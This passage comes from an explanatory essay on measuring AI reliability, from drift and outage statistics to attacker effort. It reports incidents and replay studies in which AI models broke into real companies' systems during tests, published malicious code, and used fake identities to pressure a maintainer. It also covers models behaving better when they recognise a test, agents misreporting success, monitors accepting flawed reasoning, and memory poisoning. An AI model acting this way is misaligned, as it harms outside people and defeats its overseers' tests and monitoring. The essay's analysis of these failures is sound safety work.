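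California has since abandoned the measure. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when it follows a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. The new rules, which the state adopted on 28 April 2026 according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026), also require data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. These reports should be more useful, but they cannot extend the old trend because the definition of failure has changed.

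Average rates can also hide a dangerous weakness in one setting. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links the decision to cars that drove through construction zones. Such zones may make up a tiny share of miles driven, so a car could handle them badly and still have a good overall record.

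A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that nearly half of the miles it drives carry no passenger. Its crash rate per mile with a passenger aboard would therefore be almost twice its rate per mile driven. Neither rate would measure the risk in construction zones, which requires a count of the miles driven through them.

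### Whether models wear out

Repairs are also one reason to doubt that AI follows the bathtub curve, in which the failure rate falls, levels off and then rises. Hardware's failure rate falls early on partly because defective units drop out, which can't happen with identical copies of a model. If a new model's failure rate falls, it is usually because developers repaired the model or users learned to avoid its weaknesses.

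The rise at the end of the curve is harder to dismiss, because the drift that *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* calls wear-out can raise a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about events before its training ended and 30% of questions about later events. If questions about later events make up 2% of the total at launch and 12% a year later, the model's overall failure rate rises from 1.6% to 4.5%.

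Calling this drift wear-out suggests the wrong remedy. Replacing a worn tyre helps because the new one is better, but a fresh copy of the same model would fail just as often as the old one. Giving the model a search tool might fix the problem without changing the weights. Drift also affects every copy at once, whatever its age, so replacing copies after a certain number of hours would be pointless. It can also reverse, for example when a shopping assistant that handles Christmas requests badly fails less often in January.

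The comparison works better for systems that change as people use them. The same article describes a recommendation system that keeps learning from clicks on its own suggestions and offers an ever narrower range of content. An agent that fills its memory with outdated notes could decline similarly. A copy restored to its original state might do better, and an operator can check by giving both versions the same current requests. Any difference comes from what the old system accumulated. If both do equally badly, something else is the cause, probably the requests.

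Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, report that research on AI reliability did not yet have degradation data, which track a gradual decline such as the wear on a tyre. Without such data, the bathtub curve is only a metaphor when applied to AI. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* suggests that AI may go through several overlapping bathtub curves because new risks emerge after deployment, but almost any pattern of failures would fit if enough curves were allowed to overlap.

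### Outages and broken hardware

Classical measures work much better for the machines that run AI models. An outage has a start and an end, people can usually agree that it happened, and exposure is simply time. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, applied failure rates and mean time between failures to status data from OpenAI and other platforms. The share of time that a service is available is

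availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean running time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 300 hours between outages and takes 90 minutes to recover is available 99.5% of the time.

Faster recovery can therefore help as much as fewer failures. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) reports a 71% cut in recovery time from isolating components, checking the quality of their outputs and cutting off any that kept failing. The same cut in the example above would raise availability to 99.86%. But the 71% was measured on faults that the researchers injected, and real outages may be harder to diagnose.

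Hardware faults in training clusters suit these methods for the same reasons. If n processors fail independently, each at a constant rate λ, the cluster's failure rate is nλ. If each processor runs for an average of 50,000 hours (nearly six years) before it fails, a cluster of 16,000 has a failure about every three hours. A training run that needed every processor would have a 0.05% chance of running for a day without interruption, so engineers save the model's state regularly and restart from the last copy. It is reasonable to assume at first that chips wear out independently, but a power cut or a failed network switch can stop thousands of processors at once.

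A service can have a good uptime record while giving bad answers. Claude Code still responded to users while it was losing its earlier reasoning, so a status page that tracks only whether a service responds would count those hours as normal operation.

### Failure records with a denominator

Records of wrong answers and harmful actions are rarely as complete as records of outages. Incident databases usually leave out exposure, such as the number of tasks each system completed, and accounting for it can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents for one agent and 10 for another. If the first completed 3 million tasks and the second 200,000, the first had 10 incidents per million tasks and the second had 50. Publicity distorts the comparison further, since journalists are more likely to notice failures of a famous product.

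Field failure reports are still useful for finding out how systems fail. *Compound AI System Reliability* sorts 150 incidents from production systems into 23 types of failure, which could help an engineer decide what to test.

Pan and colleagues describe what a usable failure record would contain. The operator would define failure in advance and log exposure even when nothing goes wrong. The operator would also record the severity of each failure, describe any repair, and identify the version of the model, its tools, its memory and the rules on what it may do. An engineer could then treat each update as a repair and compare the failure rates before and after it. Such records are still missing for AI agents, and Zheng and colleagues explain that companies often keep reliability data private because the data is commercially sensitive.

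A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if users' requests change at the same time. A provider can avoid this by running both versions during the same weeks and assigning requests to them at random. It would need about 17,000 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.6%, assuming that requests fail independently. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 0.8 in 10,000, it would need about 3.5 million per version, and a person or an automated system would have to check the answers.

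## When inputs are chosen by an adversary or the system recognises a test

A failure rate holds only for a given operational profile, and someone who wants the system to fail can change that profile by choosing the inputs.

Suppose a chatbot always fails on one request in a million and never on the others. With 10 million ordinary requests a day, it fails about ten times. Then somebody finds one of the failing requests and posts it online, and soon one request in 1,000 is a copy of it. The chatbot now fails about 10,000 times a day, although the model hasn't changed. The same request also works against every other business that uses the model.

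An adversary's success rate is close to the failure probability of the most effective input they can find. Random guessing would take a million attempts on average, or 100 hours at 10,000 automated attempts an hour, but an adversary can use partial successes to shorten the search. If the most effective input works only 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

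Repairs also prevent fewer failures when an adversary chooses the inputs. If 100 equally common kinds of request cause a system to fail, fixing how it handles 99 of them cuts the failure rate in ordinary use by 99%, but an attacker who knows the remaining one can still make the system fail every time.

An attacker can choose some of an agent's inputs even when the user is honest. Pan and colleagues cite studies showing that attackers can steer an agent's later behaviour by tampering with its memory or the documents it searches. A routine request can then expose the agent to the attacker's input.

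### Attack rates and attackers' effort

Security engineers often begin by describing the attacker, including the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and then ask whether the defences would hold. They are wary of relying on past attack rates because attackers, unlike the weather, respond to the defences and look for weak points.

Even so, attackers have limited time and money, and statistics can describe what they are likely to achieve with them. Effort can replace time in a survival function, so that S(e) is the probability that a defence is still unbroken after e hours of skilled work. With a constant hazard of one success per 500 hours, an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding within ten hours and an 86% chance within 1,000 hours. If 1,000 people each spend ten hours, about 20 succeed. A company could estimate the hazard by paying testers to attack its system and recording their hours,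 treating unsuccessful testers as censored observations. Marbukh's network calculation similarly gave each exploit a probability of success.

The estimate of 20 assumes that attackers work separately. If the first to succeed publishes the method, the others may need only minutes. The hazard also depends on the attackers' skill and tools, so an estimate based on this year's testing could be far too low once a better tool appears. A claim such as "testers with these tools needed 500 hours on average" is still more useful than a failure rate measured on ordinary requests.

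### Tests that a model recognises

Test results can mislead even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the runs it treats as real, but in only 0.1% of the runs it treats as tests of its conduct. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 1% of real runs for tests, it breaks the rule in about 0.6% of tests and about 5% of real runs. Running more tests would only make the 0.6% estimate more precise.

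A test can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it expected them to hurt real people. Testers therefore need to know whether a model suspects that its conduct is being tested, doubts that its surroundings are real, or both.

If a model doesn't mention that it may be in a test, that is only weak evidence that it can't recognise one. Testers gave Claude models from 2025 coding work inside an AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish tests from real use.

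Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 0.76% that OpenAI reported for models showing awareness of a simulation in its internal traffic.

### Four incidents from one partner's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

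The four incidents cover seven runs, because four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target count as one incident. The same outside partner built all the tests, so the incidents are closer to one observation than to four of how often test environments are left open to the internet by mistake. Four independent events would give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 10.2 for the long-run average number of events in the same amount of testing, while one event would give 0.03 to 5.6.

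The incidents provide more varied evidence about the models. In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the company as real but part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed part of the run, adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company from 69% to 23%.

In a run where it published a malicious package in a public software repository, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool output from the run by itself, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reasoned that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside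 the test environment in about 45% of replays. Telling it explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

A third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions in 43% of replays. If the replays that continued would never have stopped, the figure would remain 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

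None of this gives a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model runs and found no other case as severe. But seven runs in 481 million is not a useful rate, because an initial scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model had an open connection and no permitted way to finish its task. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that the first three incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

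Anthropic then built a simulated test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester adjusted the scenario to draw out misconduct. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake in its reasoning.

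Even if the 82% figure were accurate, it would apply only to situations like the one tested. Mythos 5 would cause about 820 severe failures per million tasks if such situations made up one task in 1,000, and about eight if they made up one in 100,000. Anthropic does not know how often such situations occur in use.

### Replaying the UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

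Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. But some runs shared a faulty prompt, which implied that the task had no permitted solution. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so a failure in one run could make failure in another more likely. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions but warned that they were not separate incidents, so counting them as 19 independent failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

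In October, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI reported an experiment that replayed the most serious case. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Each model then continued from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, while a simulator responded to its actions. The researchers also asked each model directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

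With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 11%. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs. A test that only asks a model what it would do could therefore badly underestimate how often the model does harm.

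All 225 runs per model started from the same episode, so they are good evidence about what affected behaviour in that episode, but not about how often such episodes arise. Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 different simulated scenarios and ran eight models two to five times on each.

| Model | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not doing so |
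|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Despite its zero, GPT-5.5 might well attack in a setting with fewer obstacles. For Opus 5.5's zero, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% if the 300 runs were independent, and 3% if the three runs of each scenario always agreed.

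Neither bound applies to real use if Opus 5.5 behaved well because it recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models suspected a test of their conduct much more often and attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may not carry over to a real network.

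The two organisations' results for the same models also differ widely. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33% of runs in Anthropic's simulation but tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's runs. The gap is partly due to Anthropic's definition of severe harm, which also included actions such as faking an identity. The scenarios differed too, and neither set is a sample of ordinary use.

### Realistic tests, monitoring and narrower claims

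Testers can make a test harder to recognise, and closer to the operational profile, by drawing tasks from real use and replaying them with simulated tools. The simulated tools may still reveal that it is a test. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has tried yet and uses that begin after it is taken, and it can miss rare combinations of conditions. Before the incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic has since added tests for that particular combination.

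Monitoring after release can catch behaviour that tests missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Claude Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring.

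However, a monitor can accept a model's mistaken reasoning. The system that Anthropic used to review runs afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. An agent's own report cannot replace monitoring, because agents often claim success after failing. Monitoring may also detect a problem too late. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier.

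The remaining option is to limit a reliability claim to stated conditions. Pan and colleagues say the claim should specify the expected inputs, the tools and any adversarial conditions. For example, a company might claim a failure rate below 0.1% for refund requests from its own customers, with no internet access and a £100 limit on each payment. This claim would not cover an attacker's messages or a new kind of request.

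It would also depend on the conditions being true. The models in Anthropic's incidents were told in their instructions that they were offline when they were not. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as if the agent were "an untrusted service account", with controls it cannot waive. In this example, the payment system would enforce the £100 limit, and an ordinary program could check before each run that the network connection was closed.
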